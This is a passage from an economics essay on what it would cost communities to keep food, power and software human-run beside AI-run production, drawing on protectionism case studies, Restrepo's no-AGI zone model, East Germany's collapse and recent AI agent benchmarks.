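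Changes in the gap over time within each industry don't explain any better when protection ends. The gap in ships has grown about fourfold since 1922, and Congress has kept the law. The gap in coal was already about as wide two decades before the German government agreed to close the mines, and the gap in Brazil may have been narrowing when protection there ended.

The yearly cost doesn't predict whether a policy will last either. Swiss farm support costs the largest share of national income of the five cases and has lasted, while Brazil's market reserve cost at most a tenth of a percent of national income and was abandoned.

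The four cases better fit the idea that governments stop paying when people can see the cost. Brazilian companies knew roughly what computers cost abroad, and German coal topped the government's list of subsidies, while the costs of American ships and Indian hand-woven cloth are mostly hidden in prices.

Swiss farming is an important exception. According to the OECD, support through prices fell from 62% of all support to farmers in 2000–02 to 41% in 2021–23, as direct payments replaced much of it. This made much more of the cost visible, yet total support has barely fallen since the early 2010s. Swiss farm support may have lasted longer than German coal subsidies because taxpayers think it pays for more than food, such as mountain pastures and villages that still have farms.

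It also seems to matter whether the buyers who lose most can avoid the cost without a political fight. American shippers could switch to trains, barges or imports. Large Brazilian exporters needed modern electronics and couldn't risk smuggling them, so their best option was to get the policy changed.

Some policies lapse unless a government renews them. The Jones Act and the Indian handloom law have no end date, but Brazil's 1984 law created the market reserve for eight years, and the German mines needed new money every year. In Swiss farming, tariffs stay in place by default, while direct payments need funds from the budget. This suggests that a permanent rule would protect human-run producers better than a yearly subsidy, although the permanent rules in India and the United States kept much less of the market than their supporters hoped, and the German subsidies kept mines producing until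 the subsidies ended.

Trust in outside supply is only a limited guide to when countries stop paying for self-reliance. Germany's confidence in the coal market probably made it easier to close the mines. But the United States still protects its shipyards even though its armed forces rely mainly on foreign-built ships to carry their cargo, and Brazil's buyers already trusted foreign suppliers when protection began.

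The two models also fit only some of the cases. Brainard and Verdier's account of persistent protection fits the ships fairly well. Cassing and Hillman's account of collapse partly fits German coal, because most of the jobs had gone before the government agreed to stop paying, but a deal with eleven years' notice was hardly a collapse. Neither model predicts what happened in Brazil, where computer makers lost their protection after years of rapid growth.

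### Why five cases can't establish a threshold

These industries have interesting, well-documented histories and are not a random sample. Many governments must have dropped protection so early, or kept it so quietly, that nobody wrote much about it. Three of the five policies are also still in force. If Congress repealed the Jones Act next year, ships would move to the group that lost protection, and the explanations above would look different.

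With so few cases, some explanation will nearly always seem to fit. If a coin toss labelled each of the five industries "likely to last" or "likely to end", the labels would match at least four of the five outcomes about 19% of the time. With five such sets of labels, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 65%. Visibility matched four outcomes, but it is only one of several features one could have picked after seeing the results.

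A better study would start with a complete list of the inputs that a group of countries protected in, say, 1960. It would track each policy until it ended or up to the present, recording the productivity gap, the cost and who paid for each year. Researchers could then use all the policies, including those still in force, to estimate how the chance that a policy ends in a given year depends on the gap.

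Such a study would still be hard to apply to the gaps that AI might create. The cost gap in these five industries is mostly between 1.4 and 5, and none of the policies cost as much as 1% of national income a year. A community that kept making several inputs at home could lose 10% or 20% of its income, which would surely be noticed even by voters who never noticed the price of American ships. There may be a critical level of cost above 1% of income, but these cases don't show where it is.

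## Whether people could fall back on an economy without AI

Swiss voters and the German government could decide how much self-reliance to pay for because people still ran their countries' economies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose this kind of choice, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

### How competition could push people out

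Economies serve people fairly well today because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI systems took over the work, firms and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

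Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to bring this about, because any firm or country that resisted would fall behind. A firm whose managers check every decision could lose customers to one that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments. Firms can copy an AI system for the cost of running it, while an engineer takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but not for AI systems. People may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

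In the mildest outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well on dividends or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities, even though the economy was very rich.

One reply is that people could stop dealing with AI-run firms and work for one another again. If they could always do this, nobody would have to accept a lower standard of living than they had before AI.

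### Restrepo's no-AGI zone

The economist Pascual Restrepo has turned this reply into a proof about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means knowing how to do every kind of work with enough computing power. People or computers can do any task:

work done = hours of human work + (computing power used ÷ α)

Each task has a number α, the computing power needed to replace an hour of human work in it. For physical work, α includes the energy needed to run machines. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually settles at a finite value and that the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

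Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of them. Food and energy production are likely examples. Computers eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task, because the number of people is fixed and growth would stop if people did any of these tasks alone. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, may still be done entirely by people.

Once computers share in all the bottleneck tasks, an hour of human work is worth the computing power it saves. Workers therefore do whichever task saves the most:

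hourly wage = value of a unit of computing power × α of the hardest task the worker can do

People whose hardest task is one that computers don't do earn somewhat less than this. Wages stop growing, but output keeps rising with the supply of computing power, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 calculations a second and that the world's computers now perform about 10^21. If they reached 10^30, eight billion people would earn at most 0.8% of all income.

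A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. An earlier draft, *We Wont be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), gives the proof. Suppose workers together earned 100 before AGI and now earn only 80, and that 1% of them, with the usual mix of skills, move to a "no-AGI zone" where they work as people did before. They produce 1 there, because a hundredth of the old workforce makes a hundredth of the old output. The rest of the economy loses only 0.8, because workers in a competitive market are paid what they add to output. Total output rises by 0.2. But competitive markets already arrange production in the best possible way, so no rearrangement can raise output. Total wages therefore can't be 80, or any other amount below 100.

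The proof works even if nobody moves to the zone, because workers could leave if employers paid them less than they could earn there. But the result applies only to the total, and some workers could lose a great deal. Restrepo expects a worker's pay to drop suddenly when computers become able to do that worker's last remaining task.

Restrepo points out that the proof fails if the zone and the AGI economy need the same finite resource, or if production has diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of workers and computers less than doubles output. In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call constant returns a strong assumption because scarce materials, space and energy could hold back an AGI economy. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does.

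Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's starting point, an economy with no automation at all. Computers already do much of the work today, so even if the proof holds, wages could fall far below their present level before reaching the floor.

The zone also needs workers who still know how to do the old jobs and have the tools for them. This is a reasonable assumption for a zone set up in the first years of AGI. But if few people had trained as engineers or farmers for thirty years, 1% of the workforce would produce much less than 1% of the old output, just as India could not quickly replace mill yarn with hand-spun yarn.

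### The cost gap inside the model

Restrepo doesn't calculate how much a zone would lose by refusing AI-run goods, but one can derive the cost gap, g, from the model. Suppose everyone has the same universal skill and can do any task. Replacing an hour of plumbing takes 20 units of computing power, and replacing an hour of software writing takes 1. Plumbing is the hardest task, so an hour of work earns the value of 20 units. The software that a person could write in an hour costs only 1 unit to buy, which takes a twentieth of an hour to earn. So g is 20 for software and 1 for plumbing. The general rule is:

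g = α of the hardest task ÷ α of the task in question

This is the rule for comparative advantage again, with computing power in place of outsiders' hours.

The total amount of computing power does not appear in the formula. In the long run, g for software would still be 20 with a thousand times more computers, because the wage and the price of software both depend on the value of a unit of computing power. Better methods could change g. If software came to need only 0.1 units, g would rise to 200. If plumbing came to need only 2 units while software still needed 1, g would fall to 2, because an hour of work would earn only the value of 2 units.

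While computers are still taking over, the gap g can rise or fall, depending on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, computers start writing software when their work costs as much as human work, so g starts at 1. It then rises to 20 as computers multiply and wages go up. If the obstacle is instead that nobody knows how to automate plumbing, people who can do it might earn 50 units an hour, which would make g for software 50. Once computers could do plumbing, wages would drop to 20 units an hour and g would drop to 20.

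With fixed proportions, the loss from self-reliance is a(1 − 1/g). A closed zone that spent half its hours on software and half on plumbing would lose 0.5 × (1 − 1/20), or 47.5% of what its people could earn by working outside. Each hour of work in the zone produces goods that would cost 10.5 units outside, where an hour of work earns 20 units.

This comparison covers only wages. In the long run, nearly all income in Restrepo's model goes to the owners of computing power, and members of a closed zone give up that income because they have nowhere to spend it. Suppose each person also owns computers that bring in 20 units for every hour that person works. Total income outside is then 40 units an hour, and the loss from living in the zone is 74%. If the income from computers grows to 180 units, the loss is 95%. The zone makes the same goods in both cases, and g for software is still 20.

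People who own no computing power would lose nothing this way. But Restrepo suggests sharing the returns from computing power through a universal income, or treating it as a public resource like land. Either policy would give everyone something to lose by joining a closed zone. A community that was self-reliant in only a few inputs could keep the income and spend it on everything else.

### When AI-run firms want the same land

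The zone in Restrepo's proof needs only people, but a real one would need fields and a source of power. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that such resources will eventually matter more than anything else. AI workers may multiply much faster than roads and factories, leaving each worker, human or AI, with less to work with. New technology could more than make up for this for some years, and wages might rise, but technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

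When progress slows, land and energy limit what the economy can produce, and every additional AI worker pushes wages down. Additional human workers had the same effect for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, but wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because the population would shrink. AI workers need electricity instead of food, so human wages could stay below what a person needs to survive. Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

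Restrepo's proof can't rule this out. A hundredth of the workforce can produce a hundredth of the old output only if it also has a hundredth of the land. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from work and land could not fall. Suppose that before AGI wages came to 70 and rents to 30. If 1% of workers take 1% of the land with them, they can produce 1, so by the same argument as before wages and rents must now total at least 100. But wages could fall to 20 while rents rose to 300. Restrepo notes that people own the land, just as they own their labour. That would help people with land, but someone who lived on wages alone would lose more than two-thirds of their income.

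Suppose instead that the 1,000 residents of a zone own its 500 hectares and grow all their food there. AI-run firms want the land for data centres and solar panels, and offer rent that starts at $1,000 a hectare and doubles every five years. AI-run farms elsewhere can grow the same food on a fifth of the land, and their other costs stay at $400 per resident. The table leaves out the residents' own work and values their land at the rent they could get for it. All the figures are invented.

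| Year | Harvest per resident | Rent offered per resident | Cost of buying the same food | Income refused per resident | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a year's food | $500 | $500 | $0 | 1 |
| 10 | a year's food | $2,000 | $800 | $1,200 | 2.5 |
| 20 | a year's food | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | 4 |
| 30 | a year's food | $32,000 | $6,800 | $25,200 | 4.7 |

The residents eat as well in year 30 as they did at the start, but they could have rented out the land, bought the same food and had $25,200 left over. The cost gap, g, is a poor guide to this loss. It can't rise above 5, because AI-run farms need a fifth as much land, but the income the residents give up keeps growing for as long as the rent does, because the land they use to feed themselves becomes more valuable.

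Tenants would fare much worse. By year 10 they would each owe $2,000 in rent for land whose harvest they could sell for only $800. The rent would drive them out however hard they worked, as Kulveit and colleagues fear in the case of absolute disempowerment. Owners could also struggle to pay taxes. A land tax of only 5% of the market rent would come to $1,600 per resident in year 30, and a closed zone would have no outside sales to pay it from. The zone would also need to own its water and energy sources, or bid against AI-run firms for them.

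Owning land helps only while the government protects the owners. A government that got most of its revenue from AI-run firms would depend less on its citizens, and it might let those firms take land they could use more profitably. Barnett is broadly optimistic about people's welfare even if wages collapse, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity, but also says that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. A zone could lose its land the same way.

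### Reasons to expect labour to keep its value

If people kept earning good wages alongside AI-run producers, fewer would need a fallback. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that workers have received 50 to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800. Automation made people richer, and they spent the extra income on things that still required human work. It also created new jobs and gave each worker more equipment.

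Tabarrok also argues that less skilled workers have already faced something like AGI. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport brought tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people into competition with them, but their incomes rose. Tabarrok attributes this to comparative advantage, which should also leave people some work alongside AI systems as long as computing power is limited.

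This analogy overlooks the cost of living. The more capable workers also had to eat and pay rent, so their labour could never cost less than keeping a person alive. Readers made this objection when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not enough pay to live on, and that human labour would be almost worthless if AI systems became plentiful and cost less than a person's subsistence. In a follow-up essay, Tabarrok accepted that nothing guarantees higher wages. He still expects people to do well because AI systems are imperfect substitutes for them, and because people will own those systems and spend the profits on one another's services. Trade theory can't settle this part of the dispute, which is mostly about how capable and how cheap AI will become.

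Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI systems produce more, the scarce resource becomes human time to check their output and take responsibility for it. They also describe how firms could use up this resource. When firms automate junior jobs, nobody gains the experience that senior checkers need, while today's experts help to train the systems that will replace them. This would also weaken the fallback, since a zone would need many of the same experts.

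Physical work might hold its value for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adapts Restrepo's model to the observation that many physical skills are harder for computers than mathematics or logic. If computers can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income, and their wages grow with the economy. If computers can do the task but need a very large amount of computing power, workers keep that share only until that much is available.

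In Bara's numerical example, output depends equally on mental and physical work, and σ is 1. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, computers take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Workers receive half of all income between those dates and almost nothing afterwards. The dates are only illustrative. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take over the physical work in year 27.

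Workers would welcome those decades of rising wages, but the higher wages would also make self-reliance more expensive. While only people can do the physical work, g for mental work in this example is the amount of mental work computers do divided by the amount all the workers could do themselves, so it grows by 22% a year, from 1 in year 11.5 to ten million in year 92. If computers never learned the physical work, g would keep growing. My earlier result that more computing power doesn't widen the gap in the long run depends on computers being able to do every essential task.

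If σ is 1 and half of all resources go to mental work, a zone that did its own mental work when g is ten million would lose 99.97% of its potential income. People outside would be about 3,000 times as rich as its members. If σ were 0, the zone would lose 50%.

### The pull of a richer neighbour

A zone with enough land and skilled people could still fail if its members left. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that staying out could be stable. In their model, each side decides what share of its money to spend on the other's products. Money that a community spends on its own products stays in the community. If the AI agents buy nothing from people, the money people spend on AI products never comes back, and they eventually run out. Refusing to trade is therefore always a stable outcome. Trade in both directions happens only if each side gets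 at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own.

The result depends on each side always spending a fixed share of its money. In ordinary trade theory, a community that was running out of money would see its wages and prices fall until outsiders bought something from it. Cai and colleagues also treat each side as a single decision-maker, but people in a real community can each decide to buy foreign goods or move away. East Germany shows how much those decisions can matter.

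Sleifer's *Falling Behind* (2003) estimates that in 1936, industrial workers in the part of Germany that later became communist produced 91% as much as those in the West. Sleifer's *A benchmark comparison of East and West German industrial labour productivity* estimates that this had fallen to about 62 to 65% by 1954. West German industrial workers were then about 1.6 times as productive, which is a small gap compared with those that AI might create. Yet so many people were leaving East Germany that its government closed the border during the 1950s, except in Berlin, and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to close the last way out.

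The productivity gap between East and West Germany kept growing after the Berlin Wall was built. By the end of the Cold War, West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany, according to research by Glitz and Meyersson summarised by the American think tank ITIF (2020). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East German productivity in 1989 would have been 10.3% lower if the country's spies had not copied Western technology.

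When the Wall opened in November 1989, East Germans could leave again, and from July 1990 they could also buy Western goods freely with West German marks. Many stopped buying what their own factories made. *East Germany In From the Cold* (Akerlof et al., 1991) reports that industrial output fell by 35% in July 1990 alone, and that the firms able to cover their day-to-day running costs employed only 8% of the workforce. From 1989 to 1992, East German GDP fell by roughly 30% and employment by 35% (Burda and Hunt, 2001). A zone without AI that let its members buy goods from AI-run producers might lose its own producers almost as fast.

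East Germany also lost people it could not easily replace. *The Nasty Gap*, from the economic research institute IWH in Halle, reports a net loss of 1.9 million mostly well-educated people between 1989 and 2013. East Germany had had about nine million people of working age. Engineers and technicians could often earn three times as much in the West, and those who stayed tended to be older and less educated. A similar loss would be a serious problem for a no-AGI zone, because Restrepo's proof requires the zone to have the same mix of skills as the old economy. If the engineers left, the zone would produce less per person than the old economy did, which would give others a reason to leave too.

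Higher pay may not have been the main reason people left East Germany after 1990. Akerlof and his co-authors surveyed East German workers and found that few would move just for higher Western wages. Most preferred to stay, even if they lost their jobs and had to wait for new ones. The researchers concluded that the lack of jobs in the East would cause most of the migration. That is encouraging for a zone that could offer everyone work, although people may not do what they say in a survey.

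The comparison with East Germany has other weaknesses. Its government was repressive, so people had reasons to leave besides money. Central planning would probably have held back its productivity even if it had traded freely, and Soviet reparations had also hurt its machinery industry. People in a no-AGI zone, by contrast, would have chosen to live there and could keep markets and elections.

The collapse of 1990 was also partly a result of policy. The government converted East German wages into West German marks one for one, which set them far higher than the factories' sales could support, and unions then pushed them higher. Akerlof and his co-authors blame these wages for the fall in output in every major industry. Ordinary trade theory would have predicted growth in some industries and decline in others. A zone with its own currency could avoid that mistake, though its members would then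 pay more for goods from the AI-run economy.

The biggest difference is that West Germany had jobs for the people who came, while an AI-run economy might have little use for people who left the zone. If wages outside fell as low as Barnett fears, people without investments would have good reason to stay in the zone, and its main problem would be keeping its land. If outsiders instead received a generous share of the income from computing power, the zone would lose people more easily, but those people would have less need of a fallback.

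## What human-run food, power and software would cost beside AI-run production

A community that kept only its food, electricity and software human-run could still buy everything else from AI-run firms. The loss formulas give a rough idea of the cost.

### The loss at today's shares

American statistics give a rough idea of how much is spent on food, power and software. The Department of Agriculture reports that Americans spend a little over a tenth of their disposable income on food, including restaurant meals. Electricity sales are a little under 2% of GDP, according to the Energy Information Administration. Software is harder to count because companies write so much of it for themselves, but business investment in software is between 2 and 3% of GDP in the national accounts.

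People still run nearly all of these producers, so today's spending is a fair estimate of the home resource share, a. It would no longer be a fair estimate once AI-run firms supplied most of an input.

The table rounds the shares to 10% for food, 2% for electricity and 3% for software. "Fixed need" means people use the same amount whatever the price (σ = 0). "Unit elasticity" means they always spend the same share of their income on the input (σ = 1). The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows what g will be for any of the three.

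| Illustration: income lost by keeping the input human-run | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, fixed need | 5% | 9% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Food, unit elasticity | 7% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| Electricity, fixed need | 1% | 1.8% | 2% | 2% |
| Electricity, unit elasticity | 1.4% | 4.5% | 9% | 13% |
| Software, fixed need | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 3% |
| Software, unit elasticity | 2% | 7% | 13% | 19% |
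| All three, fixed need | 7.5% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 15% |
| All three, unit elasticity | 10% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| All three, unit elasticity for software only | 8% | 17% | 25% | 30% |

If the amount of food, power and software people need is fixed, human-run production can cost at most the share of income spent on these inputs today, which is 15% for the three together. The limit is much higher in a poor country. Where households spend half their income on food, human-run food alone would cost 45% of income at a productivity gap of g = 10.

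With unit elasticity, most of the loss at large gaps comes from uses that don't exist yet. At g = 1,000, keeping food human-run costs half of income, but buying today's quantity of food from AI-run farms would save only 10% of income. The rest is the value of using a thousand times as much food, far more than people could eat. People might switch to more expensive diets or eat out more often, but assuming a fixed need still fits food much better.

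The elasticity for software could be well above 1. If σ were 2, keeping software human-run would cost 21% of income at g = 10 and 75% at g = 100, although software takes only 3% of income today. Electricity probably falls between food and software. A household can only use so much light and heat, but very cheap power would attract industries that can't afford it now.

The last row of the table assumes a fixed need for food and electricity and unit elasticity for software, which seems the most reasonable of the simple combinations. Even under these assumptions, the loss doesn't quite double when g rises from 10 to 1,000.

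### What people and AI charge for the same computer work

Researchers have measured the gap best for computer work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave the same tasks to people and to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs without help. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. The agents cost $2.39 with one AI model and $0.94 with another, which suggests a g of about 10 or 26. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. But the cost averages cover every task in the study, including any where the agent's work was unusable and so saved no money.

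A better test would count the failures too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including floor plans, animations, product designs and games. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

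Agents have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about twice as high as any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2's price at $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it writes, a fifth less than the previous version.

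The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. The average human price was 4.2 times that cap, so g is at least 4.2 when the agent succeeds. It is probably higher, because the center set the cap so that most projects would finish below it. On a typical $200 project, though, g would be only 1.3 if the agent spent the full $150.

When the agent fails, the client still has to pay a person. Let p be the share of the work that the AI completes acceptably, and c the cost of an AI attempt as a fraction of the human price. If the client tries the AI first every time and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the gap across all the work is:

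g = 1/(c + 1 − p)

| Share of projects the AI completes | g if attempts cost nothing | g if each attempt costs $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent in October 2025) | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.0 |

At Fable 5's success rate, trying the AI first on every project at $150 per attempt would have cost more than it saved. At Fable 5.2's rate it saves money, but the gap across all the projects is still less than twofold. A hundredfold gap would require an AI that failed on no more than 1% of the work and cost almost nothing to run.

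A client who could tell in advance which projects the AI would get right would do somewhat better, with a g of about 1.5 at the 41.3% success rate. Mazeika and colleagues call a similar measure autoflation. It is the fall in the price of the full set of projects when the client buys the cheapest acceptable version of each, whether human or AI.

These calculations assume that the AI does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The best agent of 2025 did worse on expensive ones, completing 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value. This may have changed, since the Center for AI Safety found that newer models succeed about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones.

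Someone also has to check the work. The center tried using an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In the original study, human checking took an average of 11.4 minutes per judge, so even three judges would add little time to a project that took 28.9 hours. But those judges could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which a real client wouldn't have.

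Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could run a whole firm, because the index excludes physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly argue that high scores on this index and two others wouldn't show that AI could do an entire job from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

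### From faster tasks to finished software

The gap is already large on some programming tasks. Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 converted a 50-million-line program in a day, which Stripe estimated would have taken a whole team more than two months. The report doesn't include the cost, and converting old code is the sort of large, repetitive job that suits AI well.

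Finished software has increased far less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who began using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting the AI tools |
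|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Releases rose by 30%, although coding activity rose by up to 180%. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that the researchers attribute this gap to people still reviewing and launching software in much the same way as before. The agents that work alone can't publish a release, so the 30% reflects only the other two kinds of tool.

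Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and later human work is only 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for someone to review it. At that elasticity, if writing code were half the cost of software and AI made code free and unlimited, output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level. If writing code were only a fifth of the cost, output would rise by about 35%.

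g for software is closer to 1.3 than to 2.8 or 17 if measured by releases. At 1.3, a community that refused AI in all its software work would lose about 0.7% of its income. Even that estimate might be too high, because downloads in the four app stores studied didn't rise with the number of new apps. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and its data end before the release of the newest models.

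The gap would widen if AI also took over the later stages. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of developers and agents, and found that teams with capable agents cost less than all-human teams in almost every scenario. On average, 61% of the spending on agents went to writing tests or checking code for errors and security flaws. If agents can do this work well, they will ease the bottleneck Demirer and colleagues found.

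At realistic project speeds, most of the money in the simulation still went to developers. But when the agents were capable, those developers spent 88 to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. People would still hold the jobs, but few would get much practice building anything new, a skill they would need if the community ever lost its agents.

A team of people can also outproduce a team of AI copies when the AI outperforms each person individually. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on each task, which gives the most weight to the firm's weakest task. A firm of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would outperform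 any of these people working alone. But if its copies worked together no better than people do, a firm of them would produce less per worker than the mixed team.

In the same model, the best size for a firm depends on how well its workers coordinate. For a firm of coders and writers, that size is six, because people have limited attention and lose information when they hand work over. If AI agents coordinated so well that each new copy raised everyone's output, a bigger firm would always be more productive, and AI-run firms could take over an industry suddenly. The productivity gap between human-run and AI-run firms might therefore stay small for years and then widen quickly.

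It isn't clear how close agents are to that point. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because they lost track of information or worked at cross purposes. But Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of other agents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

### Robots, farms and power stations

The gap is smaller for physical work, and the evidence is more limited. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. That is a large gain for one release, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and simulated robots don't wear out or get stuck in wet fields.

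Sceptics expect slow progress mainly because, as Bara explains, physical work seems to take far more computing power than reasoning. A language model needs an estimated 10^11 to 10^13 calculations for a reasoning task, while a robot that handles objects in real time needs 10^15 to 10^18 every second, though these estimates are rough and in different units. In Restrepo's model, enough computing power eventually overcomes this difficulty. Neither Bara nor Restrepo has evidence from actual farms or power stations that would settle the question.

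Even with very capable robots, much of the cost of food and electricity isn't labour. Most of the price of electricity pays for power stations, fuel and wires. Suppose that 15% of the price pays the people who run the system. If AI did all their work for nothing, the price would fall by 15% and g would be about 1.2. Keeping those people in their jobs would then cost only 0.3% of the community's income. For the same reason, foreign coal mines had a much bigger lead over German ones in output per miner than in cost.

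American farmers also receive only about 15 cents of each dollar that people spend on food, and most of the rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants. If people ran the farms, AI-run firms did everything else, and the need for food stayed fixed, the loss could not exceed about 1.5% of income. Replacing cooks and shop workers could save more than replacing farm workers.

Robotics may progress slowly for a long time, which would make self-reliance considerably less costly. Suppose that software has a g of 10 and unit elasticity, and that the need for food and electricity is fixed. If slow progress in robotics held g for food and electricity at 1.2, keeping all three inputs human-run would cost about 9% of income. The cost would rise to about 13% if g for food and electricity were 2, and to 17% if it were 10. Better tools would also help human-run farms keep up. Bara suggests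 that investing in equipment such as exoskeletons, which support the wearer's body during heavy work, may pay off better than adding computing power.

Equipment and fuel could also get cheaper if AI-run firms built the power stations, mined the fuel and made the tractors. Human-run farms and power stations could buy these cheaper supplies, so the cost of keeping an input human-run depends on how much of its supply chain the community wants people to run.

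### How the cost builds up along a supply chain

In a simple example, a loaf of bread costs $1 when AI-run firms do everything. Half of that pays for the bakery's own work and half for flour from the mill. The mill's cost is also half its own work and half grain, and the cost at every earlier stage splits the same way. At each stage, the same work costs g times as much when people do it instead of AI-run firms.

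If only the bakery is human-run, its work costs g/2 and the flour still costs 1/2:

cost of bread = (g + 1)/2

If the mill is human-run too, the flour costs (g + 1)/2 times as much as before. The bakery pays half of that on top of its own g/2:

cost of bread = g/2 + (g + 1)/4 = 0.75g + 0.25

Each stage further back from the bakery adds half as much to the cost as the stage it supplies. With n human-run stages, counting back from the bakery, the cost is g − (g − 1)/2^n.

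| Human-run stages | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Bakery | $1.50 | $5.50 | $50.50 |
| Bakery and mill | $1.75 | $7.75 | $75.25 |
| Bakery, mill and farm | $1.88 | $8.88 | $87.63 |
| Every stage | $2.00 | $10.00 | $100.00 |

A human-run bakery alone accounts for half of the extra cost. If all food worked like this bread, at g = 10 the community would lose 4.5% of its income by keeping only the last stage human-run, 6.75% by keeping the last two, and 9% by keeping them all. Keeping only the bakery human-run would therefore halve the loss, but the bakers would depend on AI-run mills, as India's hand weavers depend on mechanised mills.

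The community could instead keep the mill and let AI-run firms do the baking. At g = 10 the bread would cost $3.25, much less than with a human-run bakery, because the mill's own work is only a quarter of the total. A community that wants something to fall back on would do best to keep the stage that people would take longest to restart. Most people could learn to bake an acceptable loaf in a week or so, but building a flour mill would take longer.

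The half-and-half split is only an example. If each stage's own work were a fifth of its cost, a human-run bakery would raise the price of bread to $2.80 at g = 10. Real supply chains also run in loops, because farms need electricity and power companies need software. A community that wanted no AI anywhere in its food supply would also have to keep parts of many other industries human-run.

It could also keep whole chains human-run for only some of its food. If people produced a fifth of the food from start to finish, the loss at g = 10 would be 1.8% of income instead of 9%. These producers couldn't feed everyone straight away if outside supplies stopped, but they would know how every stage works and could train others.

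### Baumol's cost disease and who can pay

A large g doesn't by itself make human-run food unaffordable. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why concerts, schooling and medical care keep getting more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive.

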